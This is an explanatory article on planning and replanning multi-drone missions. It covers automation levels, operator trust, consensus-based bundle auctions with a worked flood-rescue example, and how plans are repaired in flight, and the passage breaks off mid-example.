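# Planning and replanning missions flown by several drones, and why operators accept or refuse risky autonomy

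## Missions flown by several drones, and why their plans change

In a multi-drone mission, several drones share one set of tasks, such as searching an area, inspecting a bridge or delivering medicine. Before take-off, a person or planning software assigns tasks to each drone and sets their order, a step that engineers call task allocation. Conditions change during the flight when motors fail, headwinds drain batteries, radio links drop or new tasks come in. Replanning means changing the allocation or the routes during the mission.

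Suppose three drones are searching a flooded valley for stranded people. The operator, who supervises the aircraft during the mission, sits in a fire service command post. Drone A is searching the upper valley, B the middle and C the lower end. Twelve minutes into the flight, B develops a motor fault and lands on a hillside with half its stretch unsearched. A minute later, a caller reports a man on a roof in that same stretch. C is nearest, but it has nine minutes of battery left and still has to check a flooded campsite. A has plenty of battery but is four minutes further away. Every plan now leaves something undone. Because the water is rising, a decent plan in ten seconds may be more useful than the best plan in five minutes.

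Planning software compares the options with an objective function, a formula that scores each plan, for instance by adding up the value of the tasks it completes and subtracting a penalty for lateness. The number of options grows quickly with the number of drones and tasks. Two drones can divide and order three tasks in 24 ways, while three drones can divide and order ten tasks in about 240 million. One computer on the ground can assign the tasks, or the drones can divide them among themselves by bidding. In either case, someone has to decide how much of the planning to leave to the software.

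Emergency services, delivery companies and armed forces have uses for missions flown by several drones in 2026. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) listed data gathering, transport, medical deliveries, emergency work and military missions among the uses of unmanned aircraft, and classed most flights as surveillance and reconnaissance. Air forces are also developing drones directed by the pilot of a crewed fighter.

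### Three nested loops

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of a drone (a UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle) as three nested loops. The innermost loop flies the aircraft and holds it steady against gusts. If this loop stops working, the drone falls. The next loop handles navigation, including the route, arrival times and areas to avoid. In the outermost loop, which manages the mission and the payload (the camera or other equipment on board), someone looks at what the sensors have picked up and decides what to do about it. A separate loop monitors the health of the aircraft's systems throughout.

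Replanning, here meaning reallocating tasks among the drones, belongs to the outermost loop. If drone A swerves round a power line, its path changes but its tasks do not. A fault in drone B's motor starts in the innermost loop, where the drone is kept steady, but once the health check detects it, the outermost loop has a stretch of valley with no aircraft over it. Failures spread outwards because each loop depends on the ones inside it. For the same reason, Cummings and Mitchell argue, one person can control several drones only if the innermost loop is fully automatic. Someone who has to hold one aircraft steady has little attention left for navigating it, let alone for the other two.

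In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, one operator supervised four drones on a military mission with fixed arrival times, and could ask for a later time if a drone was running behind. A request made at least fifteen minutes before the deadline was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the deadline had no chance. These odds are an assumption, chosen to resemble real military scheduling. Waiting also reduces the options in the flood, because each minute C spends on the old plan leaves less battery for any later plan.

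### Directing instead of steering

Once software flies and navigates, the operator's work becomes supervisory control, which means directing automated machines by setting goals and watching results. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's five roles for the operator, which are planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the valley, the operator decides that people on roofs matter more than damaged bridges, enters that priority and the search boundaries into the software, watches the three aircraft work, steps in when B goes down, and remembers afterwards that the battery estimates were too optimistic. Chen and colleagues point out that how much the operator needs to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were.

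Mistakes can enter at any of these points. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, collected examples from airliners, which went through this change of role decades before drones did. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Olson also reports that pilots' wrong control movements have become rarer, while failures to act when needed have become more common. This matters for drone missions, where the operator's main contribution may be to notice that a plan has stopped making sense.

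How much the software does by itself is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remote-controlled underwater vehicles, and researchers on drones still use the ten-step scale from that report:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
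| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then reports to the operator |
| 8 | The computer acts, and reports only if the operator asks |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to report |
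| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and takes no input from the operator |

A single level of automation seldom describes a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The level can also differ between control loops. A drone may run at level 10 for balancing itself in the wind and at level 4 for deciding which roof to visit. Cummings and Mitchell criticise earlier multi-drone experiments for assigning one level to all the loops, because nobody can then tell from the results which piece of automation helped.

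### Consent and exception

Most of the argument about replanning concerns levels 5 and 6. Under management by consent (level 5), the software acts only after the operator approves, while under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless the operator stops it in time. If the fire commander is busy on the radio and doesn't respond to a new plan, the drones stay on the old plan under consent, and none goes to the man on the roof. Drone A would go to him under exception, but it would also go if the planner had the wrong roof. In the management-by-exception version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, a box appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds before each critical action, and the operator could use it to veto the action.

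The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly favoured management by consent over management by exception, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. In a flood, time is short and workload is high but the task matters a great deal, so the survey does not settle which an operator would prefer.

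Requiring the operator's consent also protects less than it seems to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on faulty execution, and missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected. In the valley, the equivalent would be a plan that sends A to the roof, as the operator wants, but also drops the upper farms from the search, which the operator does not notice before pressing "approve". These were airline pilots with one aircraft each, so the rate of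 misses may not carry over to drones, but the mechanism probably does, because a multi-drone plan has more parts in which an operator can miss an unwanted change.

### What makes an autonomous decision risky

The risk of leaving a decision to software depends on how much harm a wrong choice can do and whether anyone can undo it. The risk grows when there is little time to check the choice or when the designers did not foresee the situation. Somebody also has to answer for the result. By this standard, reassigning a drone that is photographing flood damage is low-risk, because a bad choice means flying again, while taking a drone away from a campsite where people may be in the water is high-risk.

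Olson describes an accident at Nagoya in April 1994 in which several of these conditions occurred together. While the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to land, the co-pilot accidentally switched on the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The automation trimmed the nose up as the pilots pushed it down. They could not work out the cause, and the autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

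One response is to set the level of automation according to the stakes. Rebensky and colleagues report that Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels for gathering and analysing information but advise lower ones for deciding and acting when the outcome could be grave. This is sensible, but a slow decision can also do grave harm, and keeping a person in every important choice works only if the person has time to make it. Rebensky and colleagues also cite a prediction by the researchers Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes that the human operator will probably bear responsibility for mistakes in military operations. An operator who expects to be blamed has a reason, unrelated to the plan's quality, to withhold approval.

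### Trust, reliance and acceptance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator lets the automation act or steps in. Lee and See borrow from psychology a chain in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour, though other things can interfere along the way. An operator may trust the planner but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Rebensky and colleagues cite work by Biros and colleagues (2004) in which a heavy workload led people to use automation even when their trust in it was low. A log of accepted plans is therefore weak evidence that operators trust the planner.

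Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the definitions by describing how people weigh trust, as an attitude, against the risk they perceive, and then form an intention to rely on the system or not. This explains how an operator whose opinion of a planner stays the same can let it reassign the photography but refuse to let it change the search for survivors.

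The goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand, rather than high trust. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They add that trust can be right on average and still wrong in the case that matters. For example, a planner might work well over open water and badly near cliffs, where the radio link drops out. An operator who trusts it moderately throughout the valley will step in too often over the water and too seldom near the cliffs. This operator lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that varies with the particular function and moment.

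They also distinguish three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A planner built for crop surveying might have an excellent record and still be a poor choice for the flood, because its objective function rewards hectares covered and gives no weight to people. An operator who knows only the planner's record cannot predict this problem.

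Acceptance is the willingness of operators and their organisation to let the automation make decisions in real missions. It can be missing even when operators trust the automation, for example when a fire chief forbids automatic reassignment that they would willingly use. Operators can also refuse automation that their managers want. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers that management had installed, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

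Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite failures of reliance, and the field still uses their terms. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for a day or more after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The evidence they review doesn't clearly link such cases to trusting personalities. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

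Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. When the thing to be found is rare, even an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms. If a camera system spots 95% of the people in its images and wrongly flags 1% of the empty ones, and one image in a thousand shows a person, then a thousand images will produce about eleven alarms, about ten of them false. An operator who learns to ignore that system is responding reasonably, though someone may one day die as a result. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is. They use the term abuse for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it, and they hold that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

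## How tasks and routes are divided among the aircraft

Planners for several drones differ a good deal in method, but nearly all of them attack the same mathematical problem.

### The formal problem

The problem consists of a list of aircraft, a list of tasks, an objective function and some constraints. Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, write it with a variable xᵢⱼ, which equals 1 if aircraft i gets task j and 0 if it does not. The planner chooses these values, and the order in which each aircraft flies its tasks, so as to

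maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(τᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ

where τᵢⱼ is the time at which aircraft i reaches task j, and cᵢⱼ is the score for getting there at that time. In words, the planner adds up the scores of all the tasks that somebody does. The arrival time depends on everything the aircraft does beforehand, so nobody can score the tasks one by one and then add them up. In this formulation no task may go to more than one aircraft, and no aircraft may take more than a set number of tasks. Nothing forces the planner to cover every task. One that nobody takes scores zero.

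Real missions add more constraints. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, lists four that apply to each aircraft separately: its capabilities (a drone without a thermal camera cannot search at night), the time window in which a task may start, its speed and turning limits, and its remaining fuel.

Instead of using the sum of task values, some planners minimise the total distance the team flies (MinSum), while others minimise the longest single route (MinMax). *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) pairs MinSum with energy and MinMax with time. Suppose two drones wait at km 0 and km 12 of a road, and there are houses to check at km 2, 4, 6 and 8. Under MinSum, the drone at km 0 checks every house and flies 8 km, while the other stays on the ground. Under MinMax, both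 drones fly and the longest route drops to 6 km, so the job finishes sooner, but the team flies 10 km in total.

The choice of objective can also change which planning method looks best. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods on a simulated grid where four robots had to visit ten targets over imperfect radio links. A genetic algorithm was best at keeping the longest route of any robot short, at an average of 24.5 steps. A method in which each robot predicts what its neighbours will do gave the least total travel, averaging 67.0 steps, only slightly less than the genetic algorithm's 67.2.

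### Why exact answers take too long

With m aircraft and n tasks, and no limit on how many tasks each aircraft can take, there are (n + m − 1)! / (m − 1)! ways to divide and order the tasks. Four drones and fifteen tasks give about a quadrillion possible plans, and a computer that scored a million of them a second would need 34 years to score them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

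The standard exact approach is integer programming, which avoids scoring every plan. The solver first allows tasks to be split, with 0.6 of a task going to one drone and 0.4 to another. This version is easy to solve, and no real plan can beat its score. The solver then fixes one of the fractions at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves each branch, and repeats the process. It discards a branch when the best possible score there is lower than that of a real plan it has already found. If the solver finishes, its plan is provably the best. If someone stops it early, it still returns the best plan so far and a ceiling on how much better any other plan could be. Most faster methods don't provide such a ceiling.

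But the number of branches can grow exponentially. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), Li, Ren and colleagues timed a commercial solver on simulated pick-up and delivery jobs. It needed 4 seconds for nine tasks and 33 seconds for twelve. With fifteen tasks, it had not finished when they stopped it after 600 seconds. Their approximate method never took more than 0.4 seconds, but its routes were 10% to 34% longer than the best ones the solver had found. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025), a different integer-programming planner hit the same 600-second limit at 20 tasks.

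Taking ten minutes to compute a plan may be fine the evening before a bridge inspection, but not during a flood. Faster computers help only to a limited extent, because each extra task multiplies the computation required.

Most central planners therefore use heuristic search, which looks for a good plan without proving that it is the best. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), an overview of drone research, lists genetic algorithms, particle swarm optimisation and simulated annealing as common choices. Simulated annealing starts from any complete plan and makes small random changes, such as swapping two tasks. It keeps every change that improves the score. Early on it also keeps some that worsen the score, so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre plan that no single small change can improve. It gradually stops accepting these worse plans as the search continues. A genetic algorithm keeps a population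 of plans and combines parts of the better ones.

Exact solvers are still useful inside larger planners. Li and colleagues first group nearby tasks, then auction the groups to the robots, and finally run an integer program to choose and order the tasks within each group. The solver is fast on groups this small, taking less than 0.7 seconds in every test with up to 18 tasks per group. But no later step changes the grouping, so a poor grouping limits how good the final plan can be.

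### Paths that an aircraft can fly

Planning routes requires the distances between tasks, and many planners use straight-line distances. This works for a quadcopter, which can stop and turn on the spot. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving forward and cannot turn more tightly than some minimum radius. The shortest path it can fly, called a Dubins path, usually consists of arcs of that radius joined by a straight line.

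A drone with a turning radius of 80 metres flies 200 metres to reach a point 200 metres straight ahead. To reach a point 200 metres directly behind it, the drone has to turn through about 224 degrees, which takes 312 metres, and then fly another 200 metres straight. The second path is 2.6 times as long, although both points are equally far from the drone. In general, the path length is R·θ + √(d² − R²), where R is the turning radius, θ the angle turned in radians and d the distance from the centre of the turning circle to the target. The planner calculates this for a left turn and a right turn and uses the shorter path.

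Conventional planners allocate tasks by straight-line distance and smooth the routes afterwards, when it is too late to change the assignments. In *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the Dubins length to allocate the tasks. In one of their simulations, four fixed-wing drones share 20 tasks in a square of 2.5 km by 2.5 km. After its first task, drone 1 can go to task 17 or task 19. The straight-line planner picks 19 because it is closer, but the drone would have to turn round to reach it, so the Dubins planner picks 17. That choice affects later assignments, and three of the four drones end up with different tasks under the two planners.

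A different allocation need not be a better one, however. Liu and colleagues ran 50 random missions with 25 tasks each. Simulated annealing, their benchmark, produced the shortest routes:

| Method | Average total distance | Gap between longest and shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest task first, straight-line distance | 27.1 km | 1.4 km |
| Nearest task first, Dubins distance | 27.3 km | 1.4 km |
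| Nearest task first, Dubins distance, tasks grouped beforehand | 23.3 km | 3.9 km |
| Simulated annealing | 21.2 km | 4.8 km |

The grouping step shortened the routes by first giving each drone its own cluster of tasks, which keeps the routes from crossing. Switching from straight lines to Dubins lengths did not shorten the routes at all, probably because a drone that always goes to the nearest task next makes short-sighted choices even when the next leg is measured more accurately. The Dubins length might matter more in more cramped areas, where turns make up more of each leg.

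The stronger reasons to use Dubins lengths are that the planner knows from the outset how long each leg will really take and that the drone can fly the plan as it stands. The method is also fast. One decision took about 0.0003 seconds, against 3.2 seconds for annealing, but the method's routes were 9.57% longer on average. Annealing is itself a heuristic, so the gap to the best possible plan may be somewhat larger. The simulations also assume ample fuel and no obstacles, and neither assumption would hold in a flooded valley with power lines.

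### Settling the allocation by bidding

A central solver needs up-to-date information from every aircraft and a working link to send the plan back. If the computer or the link fails, the aircraft get no new plan. In decentralised planning, the aircraft divide the tasks among themselves by exchanging messages. The most widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published in 2009. Researchers still use it as the standard of comparison in 2026.

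CBBA works like an auction without an auctioneer. Each aircraft records which aircraft is currently winning each task, the winning bid, and how recent that information is. It also keeps a bundle, a list of the tasks it has claimed in the order it claimed them. The flying order may differ, because a newly claimed task may fit best between two earlier ones. The algorithm repeats two phases.

In the bundle-building phase, each aircraft works alone. For each task it does not hold, it calculates the marginal score, which is how much its own total would rise if it added that task at the best point in its route. Among the tasks where its score beats the current winning bid, it picks the one with the highest marginal score, adds it to the end of the bundle and records the score as its bid. It repeats this until the bundle is full or no task is worth adding.

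In the consensus phase, each aircraft sends its lists to the neighbours it can reach by radio. The receiver compares them with its own lists under fixed rules, which broadly prefer higher and more recent bids. An aircraft that finds it has been outbid on a task drops that task and every task it added to its bundle afterwards, then goes back to building the bundle.

When an aircraft loses a task, it also gives up the later ones because it scored them on the assumption that it would be doing the earlier tasks too. Losing one changes the route, so the old bids are no longer valid. The aircraft often claims the same tasks again in the next round, at new scores.

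The aircraft need to agree only on which aircraft has won each task, not on a shared picture of the world. This saves a lot of radio traffic, and two aircraft with slightly different estimates of where all the aircraft are can still reach an allocation without conflicts.

### A worked example in the valley

A simplified version of the flooded valley shows the bidding in full. Aircraft A, B and C start at km 0, km 10 and km 21 and fly 1 km a minute. The four houses to check are T1 at km 3, T2 at km 8, T3 at km 13 and T4 at km 18. A house is worth 100 × 0.95ᵗ points when an aircraft reaches it at minute t, so its value falls by 5% with every minute of delay. Checking a house takes no time, and a bundle holds at most two tasks. Even this small problem has 144 plans that cover all four houses.

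In the first round, nobody has bid yet. A picks T1 first because it can get there at minute 3 for 85.74 points, more than any other house would give it. It then adds T2, which is further along the same way and which it would reach at minute 8, for 66.34. B starts with T2, two minutes away and worth 90.25. For its second task, B could turn round to T3 or carry on to T1, and it would reach either one at minute 7 for 69.83. Suppose the tie-breaking rule picks T3. (If it picks T1, B loses that house to A and turns to T3 a round later, with the same final result.) C takes T4 for 85.74 and then T3 for 66.34.

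| Aircraft | First bid | Second bid | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T1, 85.74 | T2, 66.34 | Loses T2 to B |
| B | T2, 90.25 | T3, 69.83 | Keeps both |
| C | T4, 85.74 | T3, 66.34 | Loses T3 to B |

In the second round, A and C each look for a task to replace the one they lost, but neither can beat a standing bid. C's bid of 66.34 for T3, for example, is still below B's 69.83. No bids change, so the allocation stands. A checks T1, B checks T2 and then T3, and C checks T4, for a total of about 331.6 points.

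This happens to be the best possible plan. T1 and T4 each go to the aircraft that can get there first. B is the nearest to both T2 and T3, and visiting them one after the other earns 160.08 points. Giving T3 to C instead would lower that to 156.59, and giving T2 to A would lower it to 152.08.

If B lost T2, it would also have to give up T3, because its bid of 69.83 for T3 assumed a detour through T2. Without the detour, B could reach T3 in three minutes and would bid 85.74.

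### When the bidding settles

CBBA reaches a conflict-free allocation in a limited number of rounds if two conditions hold. First, the radio network must be connected, so that every aircraft can reach every other, directly or through others. Second, the score must have diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task's score can fall or stay the same when the aircraft takes on another task, but can never rise. The valley score meets this condition. For example, T3 is worth 85.74 to B on its own and 69.83 after T2, while T2 is worth 66.34 to A with or without T1, because T1 is on the way.

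Ponda and colleagues give the limit on rounds as D times the larger of the number of tasks and the product of the number of aircraft and the bundle size. D is the largest number of radio hops between any two aircraft. With all three aircraft in direct contact, planning for the valley could take up to six rounds, and it took two. The effort grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas the time an exact solver needs can grow much faster.

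A natural way of scoring tasks breaks the condition on the score. Suppose each task earns 100 points and each kilometre flown subtracts one. Aircraft X is at km 0, Y is at km 61, and there are tasks at km 30 and km 31. X bids 100 − 30 = 70 for the nearer task. The other task then adds only one kilometre to its route, so X bids 99 for that. Y, coming from the other end, does the reverse. Each aircraft is then outbid on its first task, 99 to 70, and has to drop both. Johnson, Choi and colleagues show in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* that such a cycle can repeat for ever with only two aircraft and two tasks. They add that there is no simple way to detect these cycles, since they can involve any number of tasks and aircraft, and that a fleet that breaks out of one cycle can fall into another.

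One remedy is to base each task's distance penalty on how far it is from the aircraft's starting position, regardless of the aircraft's other tasks. X then bids 70 and 69, the two aircraft take one task each, and the bidding stops. But this plan is worth only 140 points, while sending one aircraft to both tasks would be worth 169. Ponda and colleagues found in simulations that this remedy produced equally efficient allocations. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later found that it did clearly worse. The results probably differ because the missions were scored differently. The 2010 score still used arrival times from the real route, which gave another reason to chain neighbouring tasks together. In Johnson and colleagues' main comparison, distance was the only penalty.

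In their remedy, bid warping, each aircraft ranks the tasks by their true scores but never announces a bid higher than the lowest bid already in its bundle. X still counts the second task as worth 99 but announces 70. If ties go to X, it wins both tasks, and the team gets its 169 points. In simulations with six aircraft, the warped version scored about as well as a central planner that hands out tasks one at a time, always taking the highest remaining score. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the method to satellites, whose observation schedules also break the condition. The designers had to replace the standard stopping rule, which waits for several rounds without new messages, because it took too much computing time.

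In practice, losing the connected network does more damage than losing the condition on the score. If the fleet splits into groups that cannot communicate, each group holds its own auction, and aircraft from different groups can set off for the same task. Ponda and colleagues tested this indoors with three quadcopters and three ground vehicles that had a very short radio range. The team completed 22 tasks on its own. When a control centre divided the tasks among the separated groups beforehand, the team completed 37 and used a little over half as much fuel. Poor links also cause problems when the fleet has not fully split. In Lott and Honary's tests, a version of CBBA that does not need synchronised rounds was one of three methods that failed to produce stable or usable allocations as the links got worse.

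### How good the result is

If the score satisfies diminishing marginal gain, CBBA guarantees at least 50% of the best possible total. The reason is easiest to see when each aircraft takes a single task. Suppose the auction gives a task to an aircraft for v points, the highest score available at that moment. This can rule out up to two pairings in the best plan, one that gives the aircraft a different task and one that gives the task to a different aircraft. Both pairings were still available, so neither was worth more than v. Each award therefore earns v points and rules out pairings worth at most 2v, so the total is at least half of the best possible.

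Some bad cases come close to the limit. In one example, each drone can take one task, and only drone X has a thermal camera. A rooftop check is worth 100 points if X does it and 99 if drone Y does, and a night search that needs the camera is worth 99. X wins the rooftop check, Y can't do the search, and the team gets 100 points. If Y had taken the rooftop check and X the search, the team would have got 198.

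The 50% guarantee compares the plan with the best plan under the same score and the same information. If the aircraft have wrong positions for each other or for the tasks, they still agree on an allocation without conflicts, but the guarantee no longer holds for the true positions. With bid warping, the guarantee applies to the adjusted scores that the other aircraft see, not the true ones. It does not cover planners that minimise distance, for which the known guarantees are much weaker.

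Typical results are well above 50% of the optimum. Whitten and colleagues found that CBBA achieved over 90% in earlier simulations. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) found a median of 81–84% for minimising total distance, with some results below 65%, across 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*. All the robots had perfect communication, so the shortfall comes from the bidding itself.

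Rodriguez and colleagues blame bidding on tasks one at a time, which breaks up natural clusters. In their method, each robot links every task to its nearest neighbour to form short chains, then bids on whole chains. It can also claim part of a chain or take one from another robot. The median rose to about 97%, with no more rounds than before. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding on grouping. Li and colleagues' planner, which also groups tasks first, finished its simulated missions 27.4% sooner than CBBA on average, but it also accounts for obstacles when measuring distances, so grouping may not account for the whole improvement. Three research groups have now found that grouping tasks helps more than one might expect, and it seems the most promising improvement to plain bidding for missions where distance matters most.

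Plans that minimise total distance tend to divide the work unevenly, which a fire commander might not like. In the shortest-distance plans that Rodriguez and colleagues computed as their reference, some robots never move. Liu and colleagues' best plans were also the most uneven, with a difference of up to eight tasks between the busiest and least busy drones. A planner told to minimise distance can leave a drone on the ground without any sign that something is wrong.

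### Time windows and tasks that depend on each other

Basic CBBA assumes that any aircraft can do any task at any time, and researchers have spent much of the time since 2009 removing such assumptions. Ponda and colleagues added time windows. A task's score is its value multiplied by a lateness penalty, such as the valley's 0.95ᵗ, and is zero outside the window. When an aircraft considers a new task, it looks for the best arrival time that doesn't change the arrival times of its existing tasks. Each task it already holds limits the available times, so the score of a new task can only stay the same or fall, and the convergence result still holds. Differences in equipment are simpler to handle, because an aircraft that lacks the right sensor for a task just bids zero.

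Tasks that depend on each other are harder to assign. A drone that lowers a rescue line at night may be useless unless another drone lights the scene at the same time, but plain CBBA may assign the line and not the light. Whitten and colleagues deal with four kinds of link between tasks: one depends on the other, each depends on the other, the two exclude each other, or their timing has to match. When only one task depends on the other, an aircraft may bid on the dependent task only after the other has been claimed, a rule the researchers call pessimistic bidding. When each task depends on the other, this rule would leave both aircraft waiting forever, so an aircraft may claim one task before a partner has claimed the other. If no partner does so within a set number of rounds, the aircraft gives up its task, and after a few failed attempts it has to follow the pessimistic rule.

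In tests with 16 simulated aircraft and up to 75 linked tasks, plain CBBA assigned roughly as many tasks as the extended version, but as the missions grew, more and more of its assignments could not be carried out because a partner was missing. Plain CBBA's score levelled off at about ten groups of linked tasks, while the extended version's score kept climbing. The extended version needs more computing and radio traffic, because the aircraft take several rounds to detect that a partner is not coming. An operator who saw only the number of assigned tasks would have had no reason to prefer either planner.

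Other variants handle tasks that need several aircraft at once and fleets of mixed types. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both. The variant in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) is meant to reduce radio traffic, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that event-driven broadcasting cut communication by 52% without making the allocations worse. Researchers have mostly tested each extension on its own, so it is much less clear how well a planner works when it uses all of them together.

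### What the score leaves out

All of these methods, central or decentralised, look for the plan with the best score, but none can check whether the score reflects what people want. In the valley, every house counts for 100 points, whether a family of five lives there or nobody does. Suppose someone knows that T3 is a care home and doubles its value. The best plan now sends B to T3 first, where it arrives at minute 3 instead of minute 7. The new value also delays the visit to T2 by six minutes, from minute 2 to minute 8, whether A or B goes there.

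The 5% discount per minute is also a moral choice. It halves the value of a house after about thirteen and a half minutes. A house fifty minutes away is worth only 7.7 points on arrival, so the people there count for less than a tenth as much as those next to the launch site. If there are enough tasks close to the launch site, the planner will never send an aircraft to the distant house. Designers who find this unacceptable can lower the discount rate or require a visit to every house, but either change makes someone else wait longer.

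Military planning software contains the same kind of judgement. In the mission that Whitten and colleagues simulated, a strike on a hostile target was worth up to 100 points, checking the damage afterwards up to 50, and identifying an unknown object up to 10. These are placeholder values for testing an algorithm and shouldn't be read as doctrine. But a planner with those weights would give up nine identifications for one strike, even if the unidentified objects might be civilian vehicles.

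The valley score also omits the benefit of keeping a drone in reserve, although A and C both finish early and could take on another house if a call came in during the flight. It has no term for the chance that a drone fails over a crowd, or for how certain it is that a house has people in it. Designers can add terms for all of these, but each needs a weight, which means deciding how many minutes of delay for one household are equivalent to a given risk to another. Some systems let the operator adjust these weights during the mission, but the starting values come from whoever set up the planner before take-off, probably without a particular valley in mind.

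## How the plan is changed in flight

When something changes during the flight, the planner has to decide how much of the old plan to keep.

### What triggers a new plan

Five events commonly trigger replanning: an aircraft drops out, a new task appears, the operator changes a priority, an aircraft falls behind schedule, or a radio link breaks. New tasks and priorities arrive as explicit messages, but the software has to detect the other three. It can detect a delay by comparing each aircraft's progress with the planned arrival times, and it usually detects a lost aircraft only because that aircraft's messages stop.

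If drone B stops transmitting, it may have crashed, or it may be behind a ridge and still on its way to the next house. Reassigning its houses while it is still flying sends two drones to the same house, but waiting for it after a crash leaves its remaining houses unvisited. In a flood, a duplicate visit is the less harmful mistake, so it makes sense to reassign B's houses after a fairly short silence.

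A failed aircraft's bids also remain in the CBBA auction. A and C still list B as the winner of T3 at 69.83 points. Neither can beat that, so the software must delete B's bids before another aircraft can take over the task. Researchers seem to have tested replanning after the loss of an aircraft less than replanning after new tasks arrive. Buckman, How and Choi (2018) simulate new tasks in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* and leave lost aircraft to future work.

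A planner can replan periodically or only when an event occurs. Periodic replanning is simple, and it catches gradual changes, such as a headwind, that don't register as a single event. But if the planner runs once a minute, a new task waits 30 seconds on average before the planner considers it, and much of the computing produces the same plan as before. Short intervals suit targets that move constantly. In *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) simulated three drones following cars through a city and sent the planner new positions every ten seconds.

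Event-driven replanning responds to an event immediately and otherwise leaves the plan unchanged. It works only if the designers anticipated the event and the aircraft can detect it. An approaching deadline, for instance, is easy to miss because nothing happens until the deadline has passed. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) therefore uses both events and a timer. Its drones replan when they finish a task and when another drone enters or leaves radio range, and the timer triggers a check for approaching deadlines every 20 seconds.

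### Starting again or repairing the plan

In the valley example, B checks T2 at minute 2, and then its motor fails. At that moment A is at km 2, on its way to T1, and C is at km 19, on its way to T4. After those visits, C could reach T3 at minute 8 for 66.34 points and A could reach it at minute 13 for 51.33, so C takes it. Losing B lowers the team's score by only about 3.5 points, because C reaches T3 just one minute later than B would have.

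At minute 3, A has checked T1 and C has checked T4. Somebody now reports a fifth house, T5, at km 22. Finished tasks do not count towards the limit of two, so C, which has only T3 left, can take one more.

In the quick repair, C keeps T3 and the drones bid only on T5. C can reach T5 at minute 7, when it is worth 69.83 points. Going there first would delay T3 from minute 8 to minute 16 and lower T3's value by 22.33, so C bids the difference, 47.50. A cannot reach T5 before minute 22 and bids 32.35. C wins, flies to T5 and then turns back to T3.

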